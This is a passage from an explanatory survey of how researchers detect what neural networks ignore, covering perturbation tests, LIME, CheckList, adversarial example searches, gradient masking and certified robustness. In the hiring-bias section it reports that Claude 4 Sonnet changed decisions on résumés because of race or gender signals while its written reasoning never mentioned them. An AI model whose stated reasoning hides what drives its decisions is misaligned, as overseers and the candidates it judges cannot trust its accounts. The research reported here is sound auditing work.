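# Perturbation and gradient methods for finding what a neural network ignores, and their limits

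## What it means for a model to ignore part of its input

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. In an image classifier, which sorts pictures into categories, the input list gives the brightness of every pixel in red, green and blue, and the output list gives a score for each category. The network computes the scores in stages called layers. Each layer produces an intermediate list of numbers, called the representation of the input at that layer. A network is invariant to a change in its input when its output, or its representation at some stated layer, stays the same.

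Training usually aims to make a model invariant to some changes in its input. A program that reads handwritten digits should give the same answer when a 7 sits two pixels further to the left. Invariance is excessive, and harmful, when the model fails to respond to a change that alters the correct answer. Researchers can't identify either kind of invariance by inspecting the millions of numbers that make up a trained network, so they test for them. They edit inputs by hand, search for the small change that disturbs the output most, compute gradients, or construct different inputs that the network represents similarly. Critics argue that all of these methods sample a few points from a large, curved set of inputs, and some have proposed tracing that set directly.

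In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025) tested models that predict whether an intensive-care patient will die in hospital. They took records of surviving patients with healthy readings, changed the vital signs to dangerous values and compared the predicted risks. The models failed to recognise 66% of the injuries in these synthetic cases. One network's risk estimate barely changed as blood glucose or oxygen saturation became abnormal. Testing on held-out records can easily miss this insensitivity, because few of those records describe patients in a critical state.

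Other reasons to look for what a model ignores are less urgent but common. A model may reach correct answers through a shortcut, a feature that happens to accompany the answer in the training data, and showing that the model ignores what it ought to use can expose the shortcut. Fairness auditors hope to find that a model ignores certain inputs. A lending score, for example, should not change when only the applicant's recorded ethnicity changes. Even if the score stays the same, the model may infer ethnicity from a postcode, so the result is weaker evidence of fairness than it seems. Scientists who use networks as models of human perception want to know whether a network confuses the same inputs that people confuse. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that Feather and colleagues tested this in 2023 with metamers, synthetic inputs built to match a real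 input's representation at a chosen layer. Metamers from the deeper layers of vision networks looked like noise, and people asked to name their category did little better than chance.

### Same label, same output, same representation

The function f that a network computes is invariant to a change v at an input x if f(x + v) = f(x). This condition applies to a single input, whereas Liu, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Approximate Nullspace Augmented Finetuning for Robust Vision Transformers*, start from the stronger condition that the equation holds for every x. A change can also be a transformation, such as mirroring an image, rather than a fixed quantity added to the input.

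Much confusion comes from not specifying what f stands for. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, distinguish inputs that share x's representation at a given layer, inputs that share all its output scores, and inputs that share its predicted label, the category with the highest score. If two inputs have the same representation at a layer, and later layers receive nothing else, their scores and label must also match. But inputs with the same scores can have different representations, and inputs with the same label can have different scores. For example, scores of (5, 1, 0) and (2, 1.9, 0) give the same label, although the second is nearly a tie.

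An unchanged label is weak evidence that a model ignores something, since the model's confidence may have fallen sharply without changing the label. Jacobsen and colleagues provided much stronger evidence by constructing a set of images with the visible content of various other categories. A competitive classifier gave every one of them exactly the same probabilities, across all 1,000 categories, as it gave one ordinary photograph.

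### A worked example

The remaining terms are easier to learn on a function simple enough to work out by hand, such as f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = x₁² + x₂². At the input (3, 4, 0), f = 25.

The level set of an input consists of all inputs with the same output. Here it is every point with x₁² + x₂² = 25 and any value of x₃, which is an infinite cylinder of radius 5 around the x₃ axis. An equivalence class is a connected part of a level set, within which one can move between any two inputs without changing the output. The cylinder is connected, so it forms a single equivalence class. For the function x₁² in the plane, the level set at output 9 consists of two separate lines, x₁ = 3 and x₁ = −3, and each line is its own class.

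Two inputs can share a label but not an output, or an output but not a hidden representation. Suppose that a hidden layer computes (x₁², x₂²), the last step adds the two numbers to give f, and the label is "large" whenever f exceeds 20. The inputs (3, 4, 0) and (4, 3, 0) both have an output of 25, but their hidden representations are (9, 16) and (16, 9). The input (5, 5, 0) shares only the label with them, since its output is 50.

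An investigator who cannot see the formula could reach opposite conclusions about whether f ignores x₁, depending on the edit. Setting x₁ to 0 lowers the output to 16, which suggests that x₁ matters, but flipping its sign to −3 leaves the output at 25, which suggests that it does not. Because f depends on the size of x₁ and ignores its sign, neither edit alone supports a general statement about x₁.

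A search over bounded perturbations, changes whose size stays within a fixed limit, finds how much the output can vary near a given input. Within distance 1 of (3, 4, 0), f ranges from 16, reached by moving straight towards the axis, to 36, reached by moving straight away from it. The search doesn't show that f also equals 25 at (−3, −4, 0), which is 10 units away on the opposite side of the cylinder.

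Gradients replace trial changes with calculus. The gradient lists how fast a single output changes with each input coordinate; at (3, 4, 0) it is (6, 8, 0). A network with many outputs has one such list for each, and together they form the rows of a matrix, the Jacobian. A null direction is a direction that the Jacobian maps to zero, which means that the output does not change to first order, that is, apart from terms in the square of the step length and higher powers. The direction (−4, 3, 0)/5 is null, because 6 × (−4) + 8 × 3 = 0. Yet a step of length s along it changes the output to

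(3 − 4s/5)² + (4 + 3s/5)² = 25 + s².

At s = 0.1 the output is 25.01, which an experimenter might record as no change. At s = 5 it is 50. The straight line touches the cylinder at the starting point, then leaves it because the surface curves. The x₃ direction is also null, but it runs along the cylinder, so the output stays at 25 at any distance. The Jacobian at (3, 4, 0) maps both directions to zero, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

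The pullback metric uses the same derivatives to measure the length of a small input step by how far it moves the output. With ordinary distance on outputs, its matrix is JᵀJ, the Jacobian's transpose times the Jacobian. At (3, 4, 0), a short step of length s directly away from the axis has pullback length 10s, while a step in either null direction has length zero. Algorithms based on the pullback metric take a very short step in a null direction, recompute the Jacobian, and step again, which can follow the curve of the cylinder. Half a turn, about 15.7 units of travel, leads from (3, 4, 0) to (−3, −4, 0) while the output stays at 25, apart from the small error of each step.

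One can also look for a distant match without following any path, by starting at another point, say (1, 0, 7), and adjusting it in small steps that bring its output closer to 25. The gradient there has no x₂ or x₃ component, so the search moves only along x₁ and stops at (5, 0, 7). A search starting at (−1, 0, 7) would stop at (−5, 0, 7). Both endpoints belong to the level set, and the starting point determines which one the search finds.

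Most of the difficulty in this example comes from curvature. *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I* (Benfenati and Marta, 2022) works through a linear map from three inputs to two outputs, with matrix rows (1, 2, 2) and (3, 1, 5). Moving any distance along the direction (8, 1, −5) from any starting point leaves both outputs unchanged, so the equivalence classes are parallel straight lines and one local measurement describes them all. For a curved function, a local measurement can also overstate what the function ignores. On the axis of the cylinder, at (0, 0, 0), the gradient of x₁² + x₂² vanishes and every direction is null, although the level set there is only the axis. Benfenati and Marta exclude such points by assuming that each layer's Jacobian has the highest rank its shape allows.

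### How many directions a classifier ignores

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If a classifier has 1,000 outputs, its Jacobian has 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns, so it must map at least 149,528 independent directions to zero. *Beyond Local Linearity* (Szymkowiak, Pałubicki and Adamczewski, 2026) states the general rule that, for networks that encode images, the number of these null directions is at least the number of inputs minus the number of outputs. This holds wherever the network is differentiable. Many networks have kinks because they use units that output zero for negative values and pass positive values through. According to *A singular Riemannian Geometry Approach to Deep Neural Networks III* (2024), the kinks lie on boundaries that divide the input space into flat-sided regions, and the derivatives exist inside each region.

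This count does not depend on training. A network with random weights also has at least as many null directions as the formula requires, so the statement that a classifier ignores more than 99% of its input directions is, by itself, true but almost uninformative. The result also holds beyond the first-order approximation wherever the Jacobian has its full rank of 1,000. There, the output is exactly constant on a curved surface of 149,528 dimensions that passes through the input.

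The number of directions like x₃, which a network ignores for every image and at any distance, depends on the network's design. Liu and colleagues counted some of them in vision transformers, which first cut an image into square patches and pass each patch through a linear map. In one standard model with patches of 32 by 32 pixels, the map compresses 3,072 numbers to 768 and discards 2,304 dimensions per patch. Over a 224-by-224 image that comes to 112,896 dimensions, three quarters of the total. Adding a pattern from this discarded space to any image does not change the prediction. The version with 16-by-16 patches discards 2 dimensions per patch, and the version with 8-by-8 patches discards none at this stage. With 1,000 outputs, all of these versions still have at least 149,528 null directions at each differentiable point.

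The network's derivatives alone cannot show which of the ignored directions matter. A network can safely ignore a direction that adds faint grain to a scan, but not one that erases a tumour. Jacobsen and colleagues use an "oracle", such as a human expert, to make this distinction. They call a change semantic if the oracle's answer changes and a nuisance if it does not. Excessive invariance means that the model's output stays constant under a semantic change. It also matters whether the changed input could ever occur. Most lists of 150,528 numbers look like static, and researchers commonly assume that realistic inputs lie near a much lower-dimensional set, the data manifold. Inputs away from it are called off-manifold. If every realistic input to the cylinder function had x₃ = 0, the function's perfect invariance to x₃ would matter only for unrealistic inputs.

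### Where researchers disagree

Hand edits, bounded searches, gradients and synthetic matches each give a few points or directions out of this very large set. That may be enough for a specific worry. A hospital, for example, can learn that a model overlooks low oxygen without mapping everything else it overlooks. *Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds* (Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues, 2024) criticises the reliance on perturbations chosen by heuristic or gradient-based rules, and proposes reconstructing equivalence classes from the pullback metric instead. The dispute between the two approaches concerns four questions. The first is how far from an input a local measurement holds. Szymkowiak and colleagues found that trained image encoders respond to small random changes about as strongly as the Jacobian predicts, and to larger ones more strongly, before the response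 falls back relative to the prediction. The second is whether a model's response to an unnatural input is evidence about its behaviour on natural ones. The third is whether a discovered invariance describes the model or the search that produced it, as with the match at (5, 0, 7). The fourth is how to measure distance between inputs and sameness between outputs, on which researchers have not agreed. *Task-Induced Riemannian Metrics for Vision Transformer Feature Spaces* (Bond, Özlü and colleagues, 2026) calls ordinary distance on outputs a modelling choice. A different measure changes how strongly the sensitive directions count, but the null directions stay the same as long as the new measure gives every non-zero change of output a positive length.

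## Changing the input in chosen ways and watching the output

The most direct way to find out whether a model ignores a feature of its input is to change that feature and run the model again. This requires no access to weights or gradients, so it works on commercial models that outsiders can reach only through a paid interface. An auditor can also choose to test something people care about, such as the name on a job application, whereas most of an image classifier's null directions correspond to nothing anyone could describe. Many of these tests don't require knowing the correct answers either, because they compare the model's outputs with each other.

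Testing a chosen change on a random sample of inputs also lets an auditor estimate how often it affects the output. Suppose an auditor draws 300 applications at random, changes the name on each and sees no change in any decision. If 1% of decisions really depended on the name, the chance of seeing no changes in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The auditor can conclude with roughly 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, for applications and names drawn in the same way. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) generalizes this approach by treating a statement such as "Rotating an image does not change this classifier's answer" as a prediction about the classifier, and judging its reliability by the share of cases in which it fails.

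### Transforming whole inputs

Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, tested individual units inside a network instead of its final output. A unit that always responds is invariant to everything but useless, so they wanted a score that also rewards selectivity. They counted a unit as firing when its response exceeded a threshold, which they set separately for each unit so that it fired for 1% of random inputs. Then they found inputs that drove the unit close to its maximum, transformed those inputs slightly, and measured how often the unit still fired. The invariance score is this firing rate divided by the 1% rate for random inputs. A unit that fires for every transformed input scores 100, and one that fires no more often than for random inputs scores 1.

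Some of the transformations were synthetic, such as shifting or turning a striped pattern. Others came from natural video, which includes changes that are hard to synthesise, such as an object turning in depth. The video ran at 60 frames per second, and the transformed versions of an image patch were the same patch up to five frames earlier or later. In a two-layer network designed to tolerate small shifts, the score rose from 10.7 in the first layer to 19.3 in the second for turning in depth, and from 15.2 to 23.0 for sideways movement. Scores for stacked autoencoders, networks that learn by reconstructing their input, improved only modestly in deeper layers.

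A score of 19.3 means that the unit fired for about 19% of the transformed inputs. That is far above the base rate, but it indicates a tendency rather than strict invariance. The video tests also show how hard it is to change one thing at a time. The researchers filmed rotation by turning a camera by hand, which added other small movements. The rotation results matched those from the synthetic patterns less closely than the results for sideways movement did. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues, 2023) later proposed further measures for internal representations.

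### Removing parts of an input

Occlusion tests which parts of an image a classifier uses. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) covered different parts of an image with a grey square and monitored the output. The probability of the correct class dropped sharply when the square hid the object, which is evidence that the classifier was not relying on the background alone. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a systematic version in which the square moves across the image in fixed steps and the changes in output form a heat map. If covering a region barely changes the output, the classifier may be ignoring that region.

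The map depends on the size of the square. A small square may leave enough of an object visible for the score to stay high, while a large one hides several things at once. *Grad-CAM* (2016) compares squares from 10 by 10 to 90 by 90 pixels and chooses 35 by 35 as a compromise between sharp results and a smooth appearance. This choice is based on how the map looks, which has no bearing on what the classifier ignores.

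Fong and Vedaldi replaced the fixed square with a mask that an algorithm learns for each image. The mask m gives every pixel a value between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 replaces it with a constant colour, noise or a blurred version of the image. The algorithm looks for the mask that minimises

λ‖1 − m‖₁ + f_c(Φ(x₀; m)).

Here Φ(x₀; m) is the edited image and f_c is the classifier's score for category c. The term with λ penalises the amount deleted, so the result is a small deletion that makes the score drop sharply. The opposite version searches for the smallest region that keeps the score high when the rest is deleted.

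A learned mask can delete several regions together, so it can find evidence that a single moving square would miss. It also gives a direct check on other methods. For a photograph of a truck, another method had highlighted the back bumper, but covering the bumper raised the truck score from 0.717 to 0.850, while covering the area that the learned mask selected suppressed it. However, the search uses the classifier's gradients over about 300 steps, so it can't run on a model that an auditor can access only through its outputs. It also needs extra smoothing to keep the mask from fitting quirks of the network.

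*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a method that needs only the model's outputs. LIME divides an input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels. It switches off random combinations of these parts and runs the model on each altered input. Then it fits a linear function of at most K parts to the outputs, giving more weight to altered inputs that are closer to the original. Each part's coefficient estimates how much the presence of that part adds to the prediction.

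LIME can expose a shortcut that accuracy doesn't reveal. One classifier distinguished newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism category.

The absence of part of the input from a LIME explanation is much weaker evidence that the model ignores that part. One experiment on photographs limited the explanation to ten patches (K = 10), so every other patch got a coefficient of zero regardless of how the model used it. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that the random sampling around the input is a source of uncertainty in the explanation.

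### Behavioural tests on text

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents CheckList, which borrows its approach from software testing. In an invariance test, one of CheckList's test types, the tester makes a change to the input that should not affect the correct answer and counts how often the prediction changes. The researchers used tweets addressed to airlines to run such tests on sentiment models, which classify text as positive, negative or neutral. The models were three commercial services and two research models, BERT and RoBERTa. A model failed a test when its predicted label changed and the probability moved by more than 0.1.

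| Change to the tweet | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different place name | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| Different personal name | 2.4% | 15.1% | 9.1% | 6.6% | 2.4% |
| Random link or user name added | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% | 11.4% | 7.4% |
| Two neighbouring letters swapped | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% | 5.2% | 3.8% |

A failure proves that the model does not ignore the change, at least for that tweet. A pass is weaker evidence that the model ignores it, because a pass may show only that the label stayed the same.

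To find excessive invariance, a tester has to make changes that should alter the answer. CheckList also includes such tests. One, for models that detect duplicate questions, changes a name in only one question of a pair, for example from Donald Trump to John Green. BERT failed in 35.1% of cases and RoBERTa in 30.1%. On simple pairs such as "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?" and "Is it unhealthy to eat before 10pm?", BERT failed 98.0% of the time, although its accuracy on the standard benchmark was 91.1%.

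The commercial sentiment models correctly rated sentences like "I am a black woman" as neutral, but Ribeiro and colleagues concluded only that these models "are not unfair enough to fail these simple tests".

### How little of an input is enough

The methods so far mostly look for the parts that matter. One can also remove the parts that seem not to matter and see what is left. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, called this input reduction. The importance of a word is the fall in the model's confidence when that word disappears:

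importance of xᵢ = f(y | x) − f(y | x without xᵢ).

The algorithm repeatedly deletes the least important word for as long as the prediction stays the same. It can also follow several deletion paths at once to find the shortest possible result.

In SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, a model answers a question by selecting words from a paragraph. The algorithm cut the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" down to the single word "did". The model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. On average, the reduced SQuAD questions were 2.3 words long. People scored 80.6 out of 100 on the full questions and 31.7 on the reduced ones. On questions about photographs, reducing the questions lowered human accuracy from 76.1% to 40.6%.

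The researchers attributed much of this to overconfidence, because ordinary training doesn't teach a model to be unsure about a meaningless question. When they trained the models further to be uncertain about reduced inputs, the average SQuAD question kept 5.0 words instead of 2.3, with no loss of accuracy on normal questions.

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020), Carter, Jain and colleagues found the same effect in images. They looked for sufficient input subsets, which are minimal sets of pixels that keep the model's confidence above a threshold when an average value replaces every other pixel. The algorithm masks one pixel at a time, always choosing the one whose loss reduces confidence least, until it has masked the whole image. The last pixels it masks form the subset.

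On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten categories, one network classified images reduced to a selected 5% of their pixels with 92.48% accuracy, against 92.52% for the full images. It was slightly more confident about the reduced images. With a random 5% of pixels, its accuracy was 10%, no better than guessing. Four people shown a sample of the images with selected pixels averaged 19.2% accuracy, compared with about 94% for people shown full images. On ImageNet, a benchmark of larger photographs, another network needed only 9% of an image on average to reach 90% confidence.

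Overconfidence alone does not explain this result. Carter and colleagues trained new networks on only the selected pixels, and these networks reached 92.5% accuracy on test images reduced in the same way. The selected pixels therefore contain patterns that predict the category. Which 5% is kept matters, since new networks trained on random pixels reached only about 50%. The original network's responses to the whole image also guided the selection, so the positions of the selected pixels may partly encode that network's prediction.

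The experiment shows that the networks can do without the other 95% of each image while the chosen 5% is present, but not that they ignore that 95%. When Carter and colleagues ran a faster search algorithm on CIFAR-10, it selected different pixels, concentrated at the edges. These were also sufficient, so pixels that one search discarded were part of the other's sufficient set.

### Why an unchanged output is not enough

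Removing features one at a time can miss features that affect the output. Let f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂), and let removing a feature mean setting it to 0. At the input (1, 1), the output is 1. Removing x₁ leaves max(0, 1) = 1, and removing x₂ leaves max(1, 0) = 1. A tester would conclude from these two results that neither feature matters, but removing both reduces the output to 0.

Each of the two findings is correct for one edit at one input, but together they don't show that the function ignores both features. The features are redundant, so the output changes only when both are removed. The face and tail in a photograph of a dog may be redundant in the same way, and an occlusion map could then mark both as unimportant.

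Feng and colleagues observed a related effect in text. As they deleted words from one SQuAD question, the importance of the remaining words changed abruptly. "Advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after they deleted one other word. A word's importance therefore depends on which other words are present, so a tester cannot measure it once and treat it as fixed.

The result also depends on which changes the tester thinks of. The LIME paper gives the example of a model that classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro". Switching patches on or off cannot reveal this, because the tone belongs to the whole image. Guidance and tools also affect what testers find. In a study of CheckList, 18 practitioners spent two hours testing the same model. Those without guidance covered an average of 3.2 kinds of language ability and found 2.2 bugs that they rated worth investigating.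 Those who received a list of abilities and a tool for generating examples covered 7.8 and found 6.2.

Even a well-chosen change can give different results in different contexts. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked language models to decide which job candidates to interview, using résumés that differed only in signals of race or gender. Every prompt used one of four wordings to tell the model not to discriminate. In a simple setting, the models showed little bias. Among four open models, interview rates for Black and White candidates differed by at most about 2 percentage points.

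The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from Meta's public careers page. The gap for Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, leading commercial models at the time, showed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Every bias that appeared favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

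The gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared when the models answered only "Yes" or "No" and disappeared when they had to write out their reasoning first. The gaps came back when the researchers added an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An auditor who had tested only written reasoning without that instruction would have concluded that the models ignored race.

These results weaken any general claim based on one kind of prompt, but they also show why people test models by changing inputs. In one biased setting, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the demographic signal changed. Its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender in those cases, so only comparing paired résumés revealed that the signal affected its decisions.

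### Staying within the same meaning

Changing a place name or adding a typo is a change that a tester believes to be irrelevant. Paraphrase tests use a broader standard, that a language model should respond alike to questions with the same meaning. *Inv-Entropy* (Song, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical argument for restricting changes to those that preserve meaning. Let f* be the ideal function and f̂ the model that approximates it. Nobody has f*, but one may still know that certain inputs should share an output. If f̂ gives those inputs different outputs, it has departed from f*.

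They prove a version of this for functions with a single numerical output. Take small random steps of typical size σ along null directions of f*. The variance of the model's output then satisfies

Var[f̂(x′)] / σ² ≈ ‖∇f̂‖² sin²θ,

where θ is the angle between the gradients of f̂ and f*. For instance, suppose the ideal function is x₁ and the model computes x₁ + 0.5x₂. Steps along x₂ should have no effect, but they change the model's output with variance 0.25σ². The formula gives the same number, since the squared length of the model's gradient is 1.25 and sin²θ is 0.2.

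For language models, the researchers developed a score called Inv-Entropy, which estimates the variety of questions that could have led to a given answer. To compute it, they generated nine paraphrases of each question, ran the model several times on every version, and measured the similarity of all the questions and all the answers. They then used the score to predict which answers were wrong. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.788 on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA for GPT-3.5-Turbo, already an old model in 2025, against 0.734 for the best competing method. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU the gap was larger, 0.780 against 0.648.

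A paraphrase test is good at finding sensitivity that should not be there but poor at finding excessive invariance, because a model that gave the same reply to every question would show no variation. The mathematical result excludes that case by requiring that the model's gradient is not zero. Song and colleagues observe that prompts with quite different meanings often produce very similar outputs, and a test that uses only paraphrases does not compare such prompts. It is also hard to keep the meaning fixed. Their algorithm for producing more varied questions can delete a keyword or replace it with a broader term, and either change may alter the correct answer.

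### Testing combinations, and what it costs

Most of these failures arguably come from testing too little. LIME, which tests random combinations of features, handles max(x₁, x₂) reasonably well. Over the four possible combinations, the outputs are 1, 1, 1 and 0. A linear fit that weights them equally and includes a constant term gives each feature a coefficient of 0.5, so both appear to matter. But the fit misses the redundancy, since it predicts 0.75 instead of 1 when only one feature is present, and with K set to 1 it would have to drop a feature.

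*DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) tests for sensitivity that an ordinary before-and-after comparison misses. It takes two inputs that differ in one respect, such as the background behind an object, and gradually reveals both from the same uninformative image while tracking the difference r(t) between the model's scores. It then compares the intermediate differences with the final difference, d. If d is not negligible, the method labels intermediate differences with the same sign as evidence and those with the opposite sign as contradiction. If d is negligible, it labels any intermediate differences as fragility.

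Fragility applies where a tester would otherwise report that the model ignores the change. Lei You tested 72 image classifiers on pairs of photographs that differed only in the background. Among pairs with a negligible final difference, fragility helped identify those where other corruptions of the background would substantially alter the prediction. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fragility scored 0.878 and the total size of the response scored 0.433. In 8,289 comparisons between cases with nearly equal total responses, the largest of the three components matched an observed behaviour 96.4% of the time, against 35.0% for size alone. The advantage was smaller in a broader comparison, at 0.677 against 0.517.

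DECAF's results depend on how the algorithm reveals the inputs. Consider max(x₁, x₂) again, with (1, 1) and (0, 1) as the pair and (0, 0) as the starting point. The final outputs are equal. If x₁ appears first, the intermediate inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 0), their outputs differ by 1, and DECAF records fragility. If x₂ appears first, or if both features grow together, the outputs are equal throughout and DECAF misses the redundancy. With real photographs, revealing the image patch by patch instead of gradually sharpening the whole image left evidence almost unchanged but increased fragility more than fourfold. The experiments covered images and tabular data, not language models.

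Better coverage takes more runs of the model. Nine stages of DECAF need 18 runs for one pair of images, and an ordinary occlusion map with 49 positions needs 49. Testing every pair of those positions would take another 1,176 runs, and testing every combination would take more than 500 trillion. LIME avoids this by sampling, but it still took about ten minutes to explain a single photograph in 2016. In the original search for sufficient pixels, the number of runs grows with the square of the number of pixels, reaching about 1.3 billion for a 224-by-224 image. Carter and colleagues' faster version masks many pixels at once and needs far fewer steps, but it requires gradients and may return larger subsets.

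For language models, the number of contexts is the greater difficulty. Ten two-way choices, such as whether to describe the company or ask for reasoning, give 1,024 kinds of prompt. An auditor could draw prompts at random and, as before, bound the overall failure rate below 1% with 300 trials. But if one combination always produced a biased decision, it would add only 0.1 percentage points to that rate and would probably go unnoticed, even if an employer used it for every applicant. Karvonen and Marks cite this "combinatorial explosion" as a reason to work inside the model. They found the directions in its internal activations that correlate with race and gender, and set each activation's position along them to a neutral midpoint. This kept the gaps below 2.5 points in every setting they tried, but it requires access to the model's internals, which an outside auditor usually lacks.

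## Searching for the worst small change

A tester who edits inputs by hand finds only the failures he or she thinks to look for. The tester can instead set a limit ε, called the radius, and have an algorithm search all changes of size at most ε for the one that affects the output most. If that change doesn't alter the prediction, the prediction is the same throughout the ball, the set of inputs within distance ε of the original. Because the search includes combinations of changes, it can also expose redundant features, as in max(x₁, x₂), that removing one feature at a time misses.

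The size of a change depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, the ℓ₂ norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and the ℓ₀ norm is the number of changed pixels. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1.

The idea goes back to Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They doubted the common assumption that an accurate network gives nearly identical images the same label. For an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that solves

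minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1.

An exact solution is hard to compute, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of r and the network's error on label l. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found a barely visible change that worked. They called the altered images adversarial examples.

Random testing would have missed most of these changes. On MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet a network still labelled 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. The changes also fooled other networks some of the time. When Szegedy and colleagues enlarged them to a standard deviation of 0.1 and tested them on a network trained on a different half of the data, it mislabelled 43%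 of the digits, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size.

### One step and many steps

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that such changes work because networks behave almost linearly. In a linear model that computes wᵀx from n inputs, adding ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracting ε from every input with a negative weight raises the output by εmn, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. With 150,528 inputs, weights of magnitude 0.01 and ε = 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image, the output rises by 5.9. If the signs were random, most contributions would cancel and the output would typically move by about 0.015.

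For a network, the gradient takes the place of the weights. The one-step gradient-sign method uses the change

η = ε sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)),

where θ stands for the network's weights, y is the correct label and L is the loss, the error that training tries to reduce. This is the worst possible ℓ∞ change for a linear classifier with two categories, but only a first-order guess for a curved function. It was still good enough to make one MNIST network misclassify 89.4% of digits at ε = 0.25, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

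Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))).

Here α is the step size, and Π moves the result back to the nearest point of the ball if the step has left it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, placed this search inside the training objective:

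min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

In adversarial training, the inner part looks for the most damaging change to each training image, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed images.

PGD could stop at a poor local maximum and miss a much worse change nearby. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points in the ball around each of several images. The searches ended at points that were far apart but had very similar losses. The researchers therefore conjectured that no method using only gradients would do much better, although they could not exclude isolated points with a higher loss.

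### Why a failed search proves little

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) describes a network trained only on CIFAR-10 images altered by a one-step attack. At the end of training, it correctly labelled 75% of ordinary images and 94% of images altered by the one-step method. A stronger iterative search, under the same limit on the size of the change, reduced its accuracy to 0%, so the network had become resistant to the one-step method but not to small changes in general.

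A search can fail because its gradients are uninformative, which is called gradient masking. For example, if a defence rounds every pixel before classification, the gradient is zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no direction to follow, even though a slightly larger step would change the answer. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three causes: operations without a useful derivative, randomness in the defence, and computations so deep that gradients vanish or explode.

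They also found ways around each cause of masked gradients. When a defence first passes the image through a filter that barely alters it, the attacker can apply the filter as usual but compute the gradient as if it weren't there. Against a random defence, the attacker averages gradients over many random draws. Of nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018, seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially.

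Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of masking, including a one-step attack that beats an iterative one and random sampling that succeeds where a gradient search fails. Researchers then began treating the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs don't cover every case.

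A search can also mislead because of the quantity it maximises. PGD usually maximises the loss, which is only a proxy for misclassification. Robey instead runs one search for each wrong category j, maximising j's score minus the correct category's score. If the true maximum is negative for every j, no change in the ball alters the label. But the search only approximates that maximum, so finding only negative values does not prove that no such change exists.

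### Certified radii

A certificate is a proof that the predicted label stays the same at every point in the ball, including points that no search has tested. To get one, Szegedy and colleagues suggested bounding how far each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs, then multiplying the bounds. For AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, the bounds for eight layers range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000. A small product would rule out adversarial examples, but a large one doesn't prove that any exist.

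Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtained useful certificates for large networks by changing the classifier. Their smoothed classifier g adds random Gaussian noise to an image many times, runs the original classifier f on every noisy copy and returns the most common label. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability of the most common label and p_B that of the runner-up. Then g returns the same label for every change with an ℓ₂ size below

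R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

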